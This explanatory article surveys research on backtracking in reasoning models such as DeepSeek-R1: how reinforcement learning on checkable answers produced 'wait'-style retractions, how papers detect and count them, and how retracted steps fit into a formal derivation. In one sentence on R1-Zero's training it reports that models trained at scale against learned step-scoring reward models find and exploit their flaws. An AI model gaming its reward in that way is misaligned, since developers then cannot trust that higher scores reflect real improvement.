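# Backtracking and self-correction in reasoning models, and whether retracted steps are part of the reasoning

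## What does a reasoning model do when it backtracks?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the idea popular in 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with a published training recipe. Raschka (2026) observes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that such models are now a standard part of new releases, but cautions against taking the word "reasoning" literally. The word describes text that works through a task step by step, and does not imply that the model reasons as people do.

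In that text, called the trace, the model often writes a step, then "wait", and then redoes the step or drops the whole approach. Both are called backtracking, which means abandoning or revising an earlier step and continuing from an earlier point.

When a reasoning model backtracks, it gives up a step it has already written and continues by adding more text. A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. The model can't delete earlier tokens, so the abandoned step stays in the text and is part of the input for what the model writes next.

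Ordinary language models can also write out their steps. In 2022, researchers found that the simple prompt "Let's think step by step" led models to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, and that this improved results on harder problems. Those chains rarely backtracked. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer from GPT-4o, an ordinary model, with one from R1 on the same simple maths problem. GPT-4o followed one approach to the end and never checked it, while R1 tried several approaches and kept checking its work as it went.

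### Training on answers that can be checked

The difference comes at least partly from training. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure most fully for a preliminary model, R1-Zero. The company started with a base model, which had been trained only to predict text. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, so that a program could tell the two apart.

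Training then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more or less likely according to a score. For each question the model wrote 16 different responses. A rule-based program gave each one a reward for a correct final answer (checked against the known solution in maths, or by running tests on code) and an equally weighted reward for keeping to the format. What drives the update is how a response compares with the others in its group:

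advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25, not counting the format reward. Each right response then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the four right responses more likely and the text of the other twelve less likely, with limits on how much one update can change the model.

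Neither reward depends on the steps. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models at this stage, including process reward models that score each step, because a model trained against them at large scale tends to find and exploit their flaws. So a correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model made no mistakes, took a wrong turn and retracted it, or made an error it never noticed and reached the answer by luck.

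During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when the word "wait" suddenly began to appear more often.

R1's training was more complicated. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 of other kinds. It then went back to the base model, trained it on all of these examples, and applied a final round of reinforcement learning. Because human annotators had corrected some of the early examples, Marjanović and colleagues warn that humanlike phrases in R1's traces, such as "Hmm" and "let me think", may owe much to how DeepSeek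 selected and edited the data.

Users can read R1's whole trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* because, they say, those services return only summaries. This is why so much of the research on backtracking concerns R1 and other models with downloadable weights.

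### The parts of a trace

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces and found that the traces follow a regular order. They then had GPT-4o label 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and inspected the labels themselves. They illustrate the basic pattern with a school arithmetic problem about how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in all if it needs two bolts of blue and half that much white.

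R1 begins with a problem definition, which restates the question and ends on what it has to find. It then makes a first attempt, which the paper calls the "bloom" and which is usually the longest part. Here it works out that half of 2 is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3. An ordinary model would stop there, but R1 goes on to reconsider its answer in what the paper calls "reconstruction cycles". It writes "Wait" and checks what "that much" refers to. It then looks for another way to read the sentence and finds none. Last, it considers the reading that the white fibre might be half of the total, and rejects it on grammatical grounds. Each cycle gives 3 again. R1 ends with the final decision, which opens with a statement of confidence and gives the answer.

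The paper calls this repetition rumination, after the way cows chew. The cycles are more varied on harder problems, such as a question about seating eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together and rotations count as the same. Treating the three as a block leaves six units, which can sit in 5! = 120 ways, and multiplying by the 3! = 6 orders inside the block gives the right answer, 720. R1 gets this in its first attempt. Then it tries fixing one of the three, Pierre, in a seat and arrives at 2 × 5! = 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the trio. In the thirteenth cycle it reaches 240 again by much the same route. In the eighteenth it starts on a formula and drops it within a line or two, and in the twentieth it tries a fresh count and gets 480.

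The paper calls a cycle a "re-bloom" if it is long and carries a new approach through to a result, and an abandonment if it is short and gives up on a new approach. Re-blooms are most common soon after the first attempt. Cycles generally get shorter as the trace goes on, though a longer one appears roughly every five cycles, with a lot of variation between questions. Problem definitions and final decisions take up about the same space whatever the task, so most of the difference in length between traces comes from reconsidering.

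This description of R1 does not fit every reasoning model. In a preliminary look at two others, Marjanović and colleagues found a similar process in Alibaba's Qwen3 and a very different pattern in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Backtracking and its neighbours

Verification means checking a step and leaving it unchanged. All three of R1's rechecks of the robe problem are verification, even though they include "wait" and "hold on", because the model never retracts anything. Backtracking means retracting earlier work. It can be as small as correcting one multiplication or as large as a restart, in which the model discards a whole attempt and begins a new approach from the problem statement.

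Self-correction is backtracking that replaces a wrong step with a right one, without outside feedback. Readers can't identify it from the wording alone, because it depends on which step was right. If R1 had replaced 720 with 240, the text would have looked like self-correction, but the answer would have got worse.

R1's second cycle on the round-table problem notes that 240 differs from the earlier 720 and raises the question of which is correct, but retracts neither. The question is still unresolved eleven cycles later. Anyone counting backtracks has to decide how to treat competing results like these, which most definitions in use don't address.

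"Self-correction" also has an older meaning. In 2023 and 2024 researchers often used it for a procedure with at least two rounds, in which the model gives a finished answer, a second prompt asks it to look for mistakes, and the model writes a revised answer. Studies from those years often found this ineffective when the model had nothing to go on except its own text. The second prompt requests a review whether or not anything is wrong, and the request may itself hint that something is. A model that backtracks inside a trace does so without such a prompt, producing any "wait" as it continues its own text. The earlier findings therefore do not settle whether backtracking within a single response works.

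Although reasoning models often backtrack while writing, they are still very poor at judging their finished traces. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, gave models their own traces and asked them to predict whether the answer was right. The models scored 0.512 on how reliably they rated a correct trace above an incorrect one for the same problem, where guessing would score 0.5. They predicted "correct" at similar rates for right and wrong traces.

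### How researchers detect it

The easiest way to measure backtracking is to count the words and phrases that signal it. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a list, fixed before the experiments began, of phrases for reversals ("wait", "scratch that", "I was wrong"), revisions ("let me redo") and branching ("alternatively"). According to its appendix, nobody has yet checked the list against hand labels, so the counts can only be used to compare one experimental condition with another.

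Counting words such as "wait" can overstate or understate how often a model backtracks. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, quote a solution in which OLMo-3 writes "wait" 36 times, once merely to remark that 2 is 2/1, which retracts nothing. They also found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens but opens sentences with "but" 98 times per thousand. A search for "wait" would find almost nothing in that model even if it backtracked often. Nor do these words reliably show whether the model has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in each trace after which the answer is settled, and finds "wait" and "but" among the most frequent markers both before and after it, even when counting only the first three words of each sentence.

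Most recent work therefore hands the trace to a second language model along with a written definition. The definitions differ more than the shared word suggests:

- *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) asks its judge to count the places where the writer abandons a thought and returns to an earlier computation.
- Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, cast the net wider and include revisiting an assumption or redoing a derivation, which need not change anything.
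- The rubric that Roytburg and colleagues wrote for maths problems counts changes of method and corrections to earlier calculations, but tells the judge to ignore minor arithmetic corrections. Where a correction stops being minor is up to the judge.
- Lee and colleagues take the opposite line on arithmetic. A model that writes 18 for 3 × 7 and then changes it to 21 is one of their own examples of a local revision.

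Papers disagree on whether the word "wait" signals backtracking. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) separates reflection, where a step checks earlier reasoning, from backtracking, where a step explicitly retracts earlier reasoning or changes direction. Its keyword list puts "wait" under reflection, while *ReasonOps* treats it as the leading sign of backtracking.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* also reports that three model judges and a keyword search agreed on more than 85% of steps, for every pair of methods. This doesn't show that they agree on backtracking, because the figure covers all steps, including the many that are neither reflection nor backtracking. If backtracking is rare, two methods can disagree about most instances of it and still agree on nearly all steps. Human labels would help, but they are expensive, and researchers mostly use them to spot-check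 a model judge. When Kou and colleagues compared a model judge with human annotators, the judge got the direction of a trend in revisions wrong.

A few studies identify backtracking without relying on the model's wording. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that carry out their intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of text. It counts a backtrack when one answer ranks first for at least three steps, a different answer later ranks first for at least three, and the second answer is final. By that test, 32% of instances contain a backtrack. The model moves to the correct answer in 52% of the backtracks, so only about half would count as self-correction in the sense used here. The definition is precise, but it tracks only the answer, so it would miss cases where a model fixes a mistake in the middle of a derivation without changing its top-ranked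 answer.

### How often it happens, and how much changes

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* used an automated labelling pipeline and found that backtracking makes up 3 to 10% of the chunks in a reasoning trace. It also found that a backtrack is more likely near another one.

Even at a rate of 3%, a long trace can contain many backtracks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems and split them by line, giving a median of 330 segments per trace for the 2024 problems and 405 for the 2025 problems. If the 3 to 10% figure carried over to segments of that size, a typical trace would contain between ten and forty backtracks.

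Their own labels come with a severity score from 0 to 100. In one trace, a line that ends by proposing to check a divisibility condition scores 15. Two lines after the check fails, the model writes that its error may lie in the initial steps, and that line scores 70. Almost every trace contains at least one event at the mildest level. At scores of 50 to 60, where the model typically acknowledges a real problem in its derivation, between 77% and 99% of traces have at least one event, depending on the year of the problems and on whether the final answer was right. Events above 70 are sparse and tend to involve contradiction or giving up on an approach. The exact thresholds should be treated with caution because the labeller was Qwen3-8B itself with its thinking switched off, there was no human standard to compare it with, and other models used as labellers produced quite different score distributions.

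*ReasonOps* measures most directly how much a revision changes. Lee and colleagues gathered 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks. They kept the three-word sentence openings that recur across many traces and several kinds of task, and grouped them by meaning into seven clusters. They named one cluster, which includes openings such as "wait", "wait no" and "wait let me", backtracking. They then drew 1,294 backtracking events from traces on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each one in context and classify its scope.

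| Scope of the event | What the model does | Share of 1,294 events |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Re-checks one calculation, fact or claim and keeps its method | 85.4% |
| Sub-problem | Reopens one case or branch of the problem | 12.8% |
| Global | Abandons its strategy for a different one | 1.6% |

The last row comes to about 21 events. Changes of strategy were also rare after openings like "alternatively", which a model may well write instead of "wait" when it switches approach. Lee and colleagues put such openings in a separate cluster, which they called hypothesizing, and only 1.6% of events there were global, though the sample was just 192. Neither count would include a switch made without either kind of opening. GPQA may also be a poor place to look for restarts, since R1's round-table trace suggests that combinatorics problems lead to more of them than science questions do.

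The 85.4% is harder to interpret than the 1.6% because the judge's instructions put self-confirmation in the local category. A "wait" counts as local whether the model rechecks 3 × 7 = 21 and confirms it, or notices that it wrote 18 and corrects it. The published figures do not separate verification from correction, and only correction retracts a step.

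## How does a trace with retractions differ from a finished derivation?

In a derivation, each step follows from the premises or from earlier steps, and no step is later withdrawn. If step 3 of a proof is wrong, the error remains no matter how many steps follow.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, put this in symbols. They take a prefix, meaning the first t steps of a solution, and write y = 1 if it contains a logical error and y = 0 if it doesn't. Then

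y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps)

They label prefixes instead of single steps because steps after an error inherit it, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. As steps are added, the label can change from 0 to 1 but never back, a property they call error monotonicity.

Once a finished derivation contains an error, it still contains that error however many steps follow. Whether this is also true of a trace with retractions depends on whether we label the whole text or only the steps the model hasn't withdrawn. The text only grows, so a wrong sentence stays in it. But a reader who wants to know whether the argument is sound at some point cares about the steps the model hasn't withdrawn by then, and a retraction can remove steps from that set. Suppose we label the set 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. If the model makes a mistake in step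 2 and withdraws it in step 3, the labels after the first three steps are 0, 1, 0.

### Going back, and deleting

The simplest formal account of this comes from search. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, treat a reasoning task as a set of states with permitted moves between them. A chain of thought that never backtracks is a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, which ends at a solution if every move was right. Backtracking adds a move in the other direction:

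sᵢ → sⱼ, where j < i

The model checks its partial solution against the task's constraints, finds a dead end, and returns to an earlier state that was still valid. From there it tries a different step.

This fits Sudoku, one of the puzzles they use, very well, because a state is a partly filled grid and going back means erasing the numbers entered since. It fits an argument less well, because returning to sⱼ discards everything after sⱼ, including steps that didn't depend on the mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake in step 2, correctly proves something unrelated in step 3, and detects the mistake in step 4. Going back to s₁ discards step 3 along with step 2, even though step 3 was correct.

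In an appendix, Jia and colleagues propose avoiding this by representing the reasoning state as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow from u to v means that v follows from u. Most steps add nodes and arrows, while a retraction deletes some. The remaining graph is the active derivation. In the case above, the model would delete step 2 and everything derived from it, and keep step 3.

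A reasoning state contains an error if any node is false or can't be validly inferred from its parents, the nodes with arrows leading into it. Deleting a node leaves its children without support, so the graph still contains an error unless they are also deleted or can be inferred from other nodes. The same applies to the children's own children, so one retraction can require deleting a whole branch.

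Monotonicity still holds in a different form. If one graph is part of another, the larger graph has every error the smaller one has. But the state at an earlier time is not always part of the state at a later time, because steps can be deleted. If nothing is ever deleted, every earlier state is part of the later ones, and the ordinary rule holds as a special case.

Jia and colleagues propose the graph as a conceptual extension that would let a grader score the state after each step. They trained their grading model only on solutions without backtracking and leave open how to turn a real trace into its graph. A small example shows why that is hard.

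### One problem with two endings

Jia and colleagues reproduce a problem in which the model must find the least possible sum of a set of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. In their example, the model picks 7, 2, 2 and 3, adds them up to 14 and stops. That set isn't allowed because it uses 2 twice, but the answer is still right, since {3, 4, 7} also has the product 84 and the sum 14.

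The following trace is a constructed variant in which the model detects the error. P stands for the problem statement. The conditions in P also bear directly on T and W, but the drawings omit those arrows.

| Step | What the model writes | Active derivation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 = 2 · 2 · 3 · 7 (F) | P → F |
| 2 | The set {2, 2, 3, 7} works (T), and its sum is 14 (S) | P → F → T → S |
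| 3 | Wait, 2 appears twice and the integers must be distinct, so that set is out | P → F |
| 4 | Merging the two 2s gives {3, 4, 7}, which works and has the sum 14 (W) | P → F → W |

The error labels for the four states are 0, 1, 0, 0. The states after steps 1 and 3 are the same graph, although the text is two steps longer after step 3. Someone who tracked only the proposed answer would miss the retraction, because that answer is 14 both before and after it.

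Step 4 shows that 14 is possible, but the model still has to show that nothing smaller is.

In ending A, it goes back to the factors and groups them in every other permitted way. The set {2, 6, 7} sums to 15, {2, 3, 14} and {7, 12} both sum to 19, {6, 14} sums to 20, and the rest sum to 25 or more. Including a 1 in any set raises its sum, so every other allowed set sums to at least 15 (O).

In ending B, the model uses the fact that ab ≥ a + b when a and b are both at least 2. This holds because (a − 1)(b − 1) ≥ 1, which expands to ab − a − b + 1 ≥ 1. So splitting a number into two such factors never raises the sum. If we ignore the 1 in an allowed set, if it has one, and keep splitting the other members until only primes are left, we always get 2, 2, 3 and 7, which sum to 14. Therefore, no allowed set can have a sum below 14 (L).

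```
Ending A                          Ending B

P → F ─┬→ W ─┬→ answer: 14        P → F ─┬→ W ──────┬→ answer: 14
       └→ O ─┘                           └→ S → L ──┘
```

A reader could cut steps 2 and 3 from ending A without losing anything. In ending B, the lower bound is the sum 2 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 14, which the model first calculated in step 2. The set in that step was illegal, but the addition was correct, so the retracted attempt supplies half of the final argument.

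After step 2, the table lists S as depending on T, because S is the sum of a proposed set, so S is removed when T is. Ending B uses the same sum as a fact about the prime factors of 84, which makes S depend only on F. If the table had listed that dependency from the start, S would have remained after step 3. The two traces are identical through step 4, so a reader can't tell from those steps which dependency is correct.

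Whether step 2 stays deleted in ending B depends on how we draw the graph. Ending B states the sum again, and one could defend the table by counting the restated sum as a new node. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal et al., 2026), which labels the parts of traces and the relations between them, instead has annotators link a restatement to the earliest place where the same content appears. That rule links ending B directly to step 2. The graph alone doesn't determine whether step 2 then belongs to the reasoning.

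### What looks like a retraction but isn't

A retraction withdraws something that the model asserted. Traces are full of passages that sound similar and withdraw nothing.

Proof by contradiction is the clearest case. Ending B could have begun by supposing that some allowed set has a sum below 14. Splitting its members into primes never raises the sum, so 2 + 2 + 3 + 7 would also be below 14. But that sum is exactly 14, so no such set exists. The model would be writing down a false statement and then rejecting it, much as it does in steps 2 and 3. But it would only suppose the statement, not assert it, and the proof works by rejecting it, so deleting the supposition as an error would break a valid argument.

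Lee, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish a proof by contradiction from a retraction by giving assumptions their own type of node. Steps within an assumption's scope are valid or invalid relative to that assumption. They use the same "attack" arrow when a later step refutes an assumption and when it corrects an earlier claim, so the type of node at the start of the arrow shows which of the two has happened.

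Eliminating a case works in a similar way. Exactly one member of any allowed set is divisible by 7. If that member is 14 or more, the sum is at least 19, so it must be 7. A model that tries 14, finds the sum too large and moves on has ruled out part of the search, and its conclusion depends on that step, even though it may sound as if it is giving up on an idea. Eliminating cases is much more common than proof by contradiction. In 1,260 traces from five models, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which a model takes up one assumption after another.

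Guesses are harder to classify. "Maybe the answer is 15?" doesn't assert anything, so a model that drops it hasn't retracted a claim. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, count such hedges separately from backtracking, which requires the model to recognise an error or contradiction in its earlier reasoning and change direction. This distinction works for clear cases, but models often write sentences like "I think {2, 2, 3, 7} should work", which fall somewhere between a guess and an assertion.

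A model can also refine an earlier step without retracting it. It may write that the least sum is at most 15, because {2, 6, 7} works, and later that it is at most 14. The second bound is tighter, but the first is still true. If the model had written that the least sum *is* 15, changing it to 14 would be a retraction. Some definitions don't make this distinction. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), which turns traces into trees, labels a step as backtracking if it "revises, corrects, or adjusts" an earlier one, and an adjustment can leave the earlier step true.

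A change of plan doesn't have to retract anything either. Suppose the model starts listing sets as in ending A, stops halfway and switches to the inequality. Under the judge prompt in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a change of strategy in mid-reasoning counts as backtracking. But every sum on the half-finished list is still correct, so the model has discarded the attempt without retracting any steps. Jia and colleagues' definition doesn't require deleting the list, so it can stay in the active derivation with no arrow leading from it to the answer.

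### Finding the active derivation in a real trace

The constructed trace is easy to read because step 3 identifies the error and marks what is withdrawn. Without step 3, the trace would contain {2, 2, 3, 7} followed by {3, 4, 7}, and a reader would have to work out whether the second set replaces the first or is another way to get 14. Only a reader who remembered that the integers must be distinct could rule out the first set, and that reader would be correcting the trace as well as reading it.

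Silent conflicts like this are common enough that Salimi and colleagues count them separately, as steps whose claim the model later contradicts without ever acknowledging or resolving the conflict. R1's round-table trace contains one, in which 720 and 240 both remain for many cycles. A rule that keeps only the latest claim would, at R1's second cycle, delete the correct answer and keep the wrong one.

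Explicit doubt is only a little more help. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues studied three reasoning models on maths and science problems. Of the steps that the models commented on positively, 78.1% were correct, compared with 66.2% of those that drew uncertain comments and 45.6% of those that drew negative ones. A step's correctness doesn't establish whether the model withdrew it, so an active derivation has to leave out withdrawn steps even if they were correct, and keep steps that the model questioned or criticised but didn't withdraw.

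A model sometimes stops using a line of reasoning without retracting it. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which Qwen3-8B splits a logic puzzle into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it drops Case 2 without retracting it, although that case could still have led to the solution. At step 112 it rejects Case 1, and at step 113 it moves on. Steps 86 and 113 both contain the kind of word that signals a switch, but only the switch at step 113 follows a rejection.

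Li and colleagues can tell whether a trace has left a dead end or a branch that could still have led to a solution, because they work with puzzles and planning tasks, where a program can compute whether a solution is still reachable. The wording of a trace rarely shows this, so they gave their human reviewers the reconstructed history of each abandoned branch as well as the text. Even then, the reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as abandoning a branch too early, and 27% of those flagged by counting switch words. For ordinary maths problems, there is usually no such program, so a person or another language model has to judge.

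Several groups have nevertheless mapped whole traces. The early maps were often trees, where each step has a single parent. Trees show branching well, but they can't show merging, where one step draws on several others, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. Both endings of the product-84 trace merge steps, because the answer needs one argument that 14 is possible and another that nothing smaller is. ARBOR is also a tree, but each of its nodes stores the results accumulated so far, which avoids part of the problem.

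Zhang and colleagues use a directed acyclic graph and have a language model choose the parents of each step. They then extract a "dominant path" from the problem to the final answer. This path is close to an active derivation but stricter, since it also drops unretracted side checks. To keep the task manageable, the model chooses parents only from the current main branch and a few endpoints of other branches. They find this sufficient in practice, but the model could miss a reuse like the one in ending B if the useful result lay in the middle of a long abandoned branch.

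The first version of *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) suggested a more direct test, which is to trace the arrows backwards from the answer to see which steps it depends on. The 2026 version applies this test to errors. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no path to a final answer. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and only 14.4% fed into a wrong one. In a finished derivation, a wrong step invalidates everything after it, so these figures suggest that real traces are very far from derivations.

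The percentages depend on the arrows being correct, though, because a missing arrow can make a wrong step look harmless. Human annotators agreed closely on 31 traces (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 for the arrows). But a language model drew the arrows for the full set of 1,260 traces, and compared with the human versions it had an F1 score of 0.65 out of 1, a measure that penalises both missed and spurious arrows.

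Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used a quicker method. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite each trace as code for drawing a graph, with failed attempts in a different colour. The code ran every time, but that shows only that it was valid, and Feng and colleagues say that extracting a faithful graph is challenging. They also warn that "failed" means abandoned, not incorrect. A trace can therefore end in a wrong answer even when every node is marked as successful.

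The labels also differ in whether they provide for retractions. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) sorts the links between steps into inference, background knowledge, observation, meta-reflection and repetition, with no separate category for retractions. *ReasoningFlow* has a "backtrack" link, but it joins one plan to an alternative plan. Step 3 of the product-84 trace rejects a claim, so it would get a "negative" or "attack" link instead.

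All of these maps keep the abandoned material and mark it, whereas Jia and colleagues' reasoning state removes it. Removal gives a cleaner argument to check but loses information. When a model rejects a hypothesis, ARBOR closes that node and everything below it but leaves them in the tree, so it can detect when the model later derives something from the rejected hypothesis. Li and colleagues found this often in failed attempts at the 24 Game, where the task is to combine given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. If the graph had deleted the hypothesis, the new step would have nothing to attach to and would look like an unsupported conclusion.

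## Where does backtracking come from, and what sets it off inside the model?

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek credits reinforcement learning for R1-Zero's backtracking. The company stresses that it never taught the model how to reason, yet the model came to check its work, reconsider steps and try other approaches. DeepSeek had skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

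The best-known evidence is the "aha moment", a passage written by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some text that the paper omits, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

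All the algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the second attempt opens with the same step as the first. So the passage shows a restart, but a reader can't tell whether the model was correcting anything.

DeepSeek also counted reflective words during training, according to the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Three people drew up a list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "but", "however" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

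The overall rise may only reflect longer responses, since the supplement doesn't mention adjusting for length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's correct answers to a set of maths questions were about eight times as long as its base model's. If the answers to DeepSeek's own questions grew by a similar amount, the ten words together became no more common per line of text.

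At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that point. The extra room may have contributed to the spikes in the use of "wait", but length alone can't explain them, because the word was almost absent at the start.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. They used DeepSeek's template and sampled eight responses per question at each of several randomness settings.

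They counted a response as reflective only if two detectors both flagged it. One searched for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", but not "wait", which produced too many false positives. The other was GPT-4o-mini. Each made mistakes on its own. The phrase list flagged a response in which the model proposed to increase a number k and "check again", which is a routine search. GPT-4o-mini flagged one in which the model tried 496, rejected it because it wasn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492.

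The base model did reflect on some questions. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. R1-Zero reflected more often, so training seems to have strengthened a behavior the base model already had. However, a question counted if any of its eight responses contained reflection, so the count shows that the base model can reflect but not that it usually does.

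DeepSeek's model could have learned to backtrack from its pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges in its supplement that the data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written-out reasoning. The data also contained web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. The data stops in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so those answers would have come from ordinary language models.

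In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI looked for reflection in 40 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of the open model OLMo-2, at three sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question and a chain of thought containing a planted error, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. In a second version, they used wrong chains that the model had written itself, on questions every checkpoint of that size had got wrong.

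The six question sets gave 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set. In 231 of them, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error, and in 154 it recovered from at least one of its own. Some sets had thousands of questions, so a single recovery is weak evidence and the trend is more informative. Accuracy on planted errors rose steadily with the computing power spent on pretraining (the average correlation with its logarithm was 0.76). The correlation was weaker for the models' own errors, ranging from 0.09 to 0.69. On one set of coding questions, the checkpoints began pointing out their own mistakes well before they could fix them.

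The researchers supplied the "Wait," themselves, so they also measured its effect. On one set of maths questions, they compared it with no cue at all and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". The results fitted a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error after "Wait,". A is the accuracy when the cue states that there is a mistake, and B is the accuracy with no cue, counting only correct responses that never mention an error. With invented values of e = 0.4, A = 0.7 and B = 0.2, accuracy after "Wait," would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. Once a checkpoint had acknowledged an error after a bare "Wait,", it did about as well as if the researchers had told it there was a mistake. More pretraining raised e.

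Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found, in *From Emergence to Control*, that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of its responses to 500 MATH problems. They then took traces from a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, cut each one just before a "wait", and had the base model continue. The base model reflected in 18.6% of these cases, compared with nearly 100% for the reasoning model. So base models seldom reflect partly because they seldom write the kind of text that reflection follows. However, the traces were also in the reasoning model's style, which may itself have prompted the base model to reflect.

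### Where the word "wait" comes from

A model that can continue from a supplied "Wait," may still rarely write the word unprompted. The finished base version of OLMo-2 7B, whose checkpoints Essential AI studied, writes "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens.

That figure comes from Kou and colleagues, who tracked "wait" across 120 models and checkpoints from the training histories of open models. They looked at 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as R1-Zero did, and started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Yet in 17 of the 18 runs, the final model still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens, and no similar opener such as "hmm" or "hold on" replaced it. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait"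 four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B, which came to use the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly to open real self-corrections. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 still rarely used the word after the same training. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller base model had already learned it from reasoning data in pretraining, but they can't confirm this.

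Models that often write "wait" usually learned to do so from their training data. OLMo-3 wrote it about 0.04 times per thousand tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage in which its developers included reasoning traces. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from base models that did not use "wait", 13 began using it. The exception was OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which tends to write "but" instead.

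Reinforcement learning can then increase or remove the habit:

| Starting model | Training that followed | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B base | Reinforcement learning (General-Reasoner) | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B base | Reinforcement learning | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B base | Reinforcement learning | 5.07 | 12.68 |
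| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned on 512 traces with sentences opening "Wait" | Reinforcement learning, Kou and colleagues' own recipe | 7.52 | 0 |

In the last row, the habit of writing "wait" disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also vanished when Kou and colleagues raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. This is evidence against the explanation that training favoured shorter text because many of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit and earned no reward. Their recipe didn't make the word more frequent on the OLMo-3 base either, although OLMo-3's own recipe did. They leave open how much depends on the recipe and how much on where the model got the word.

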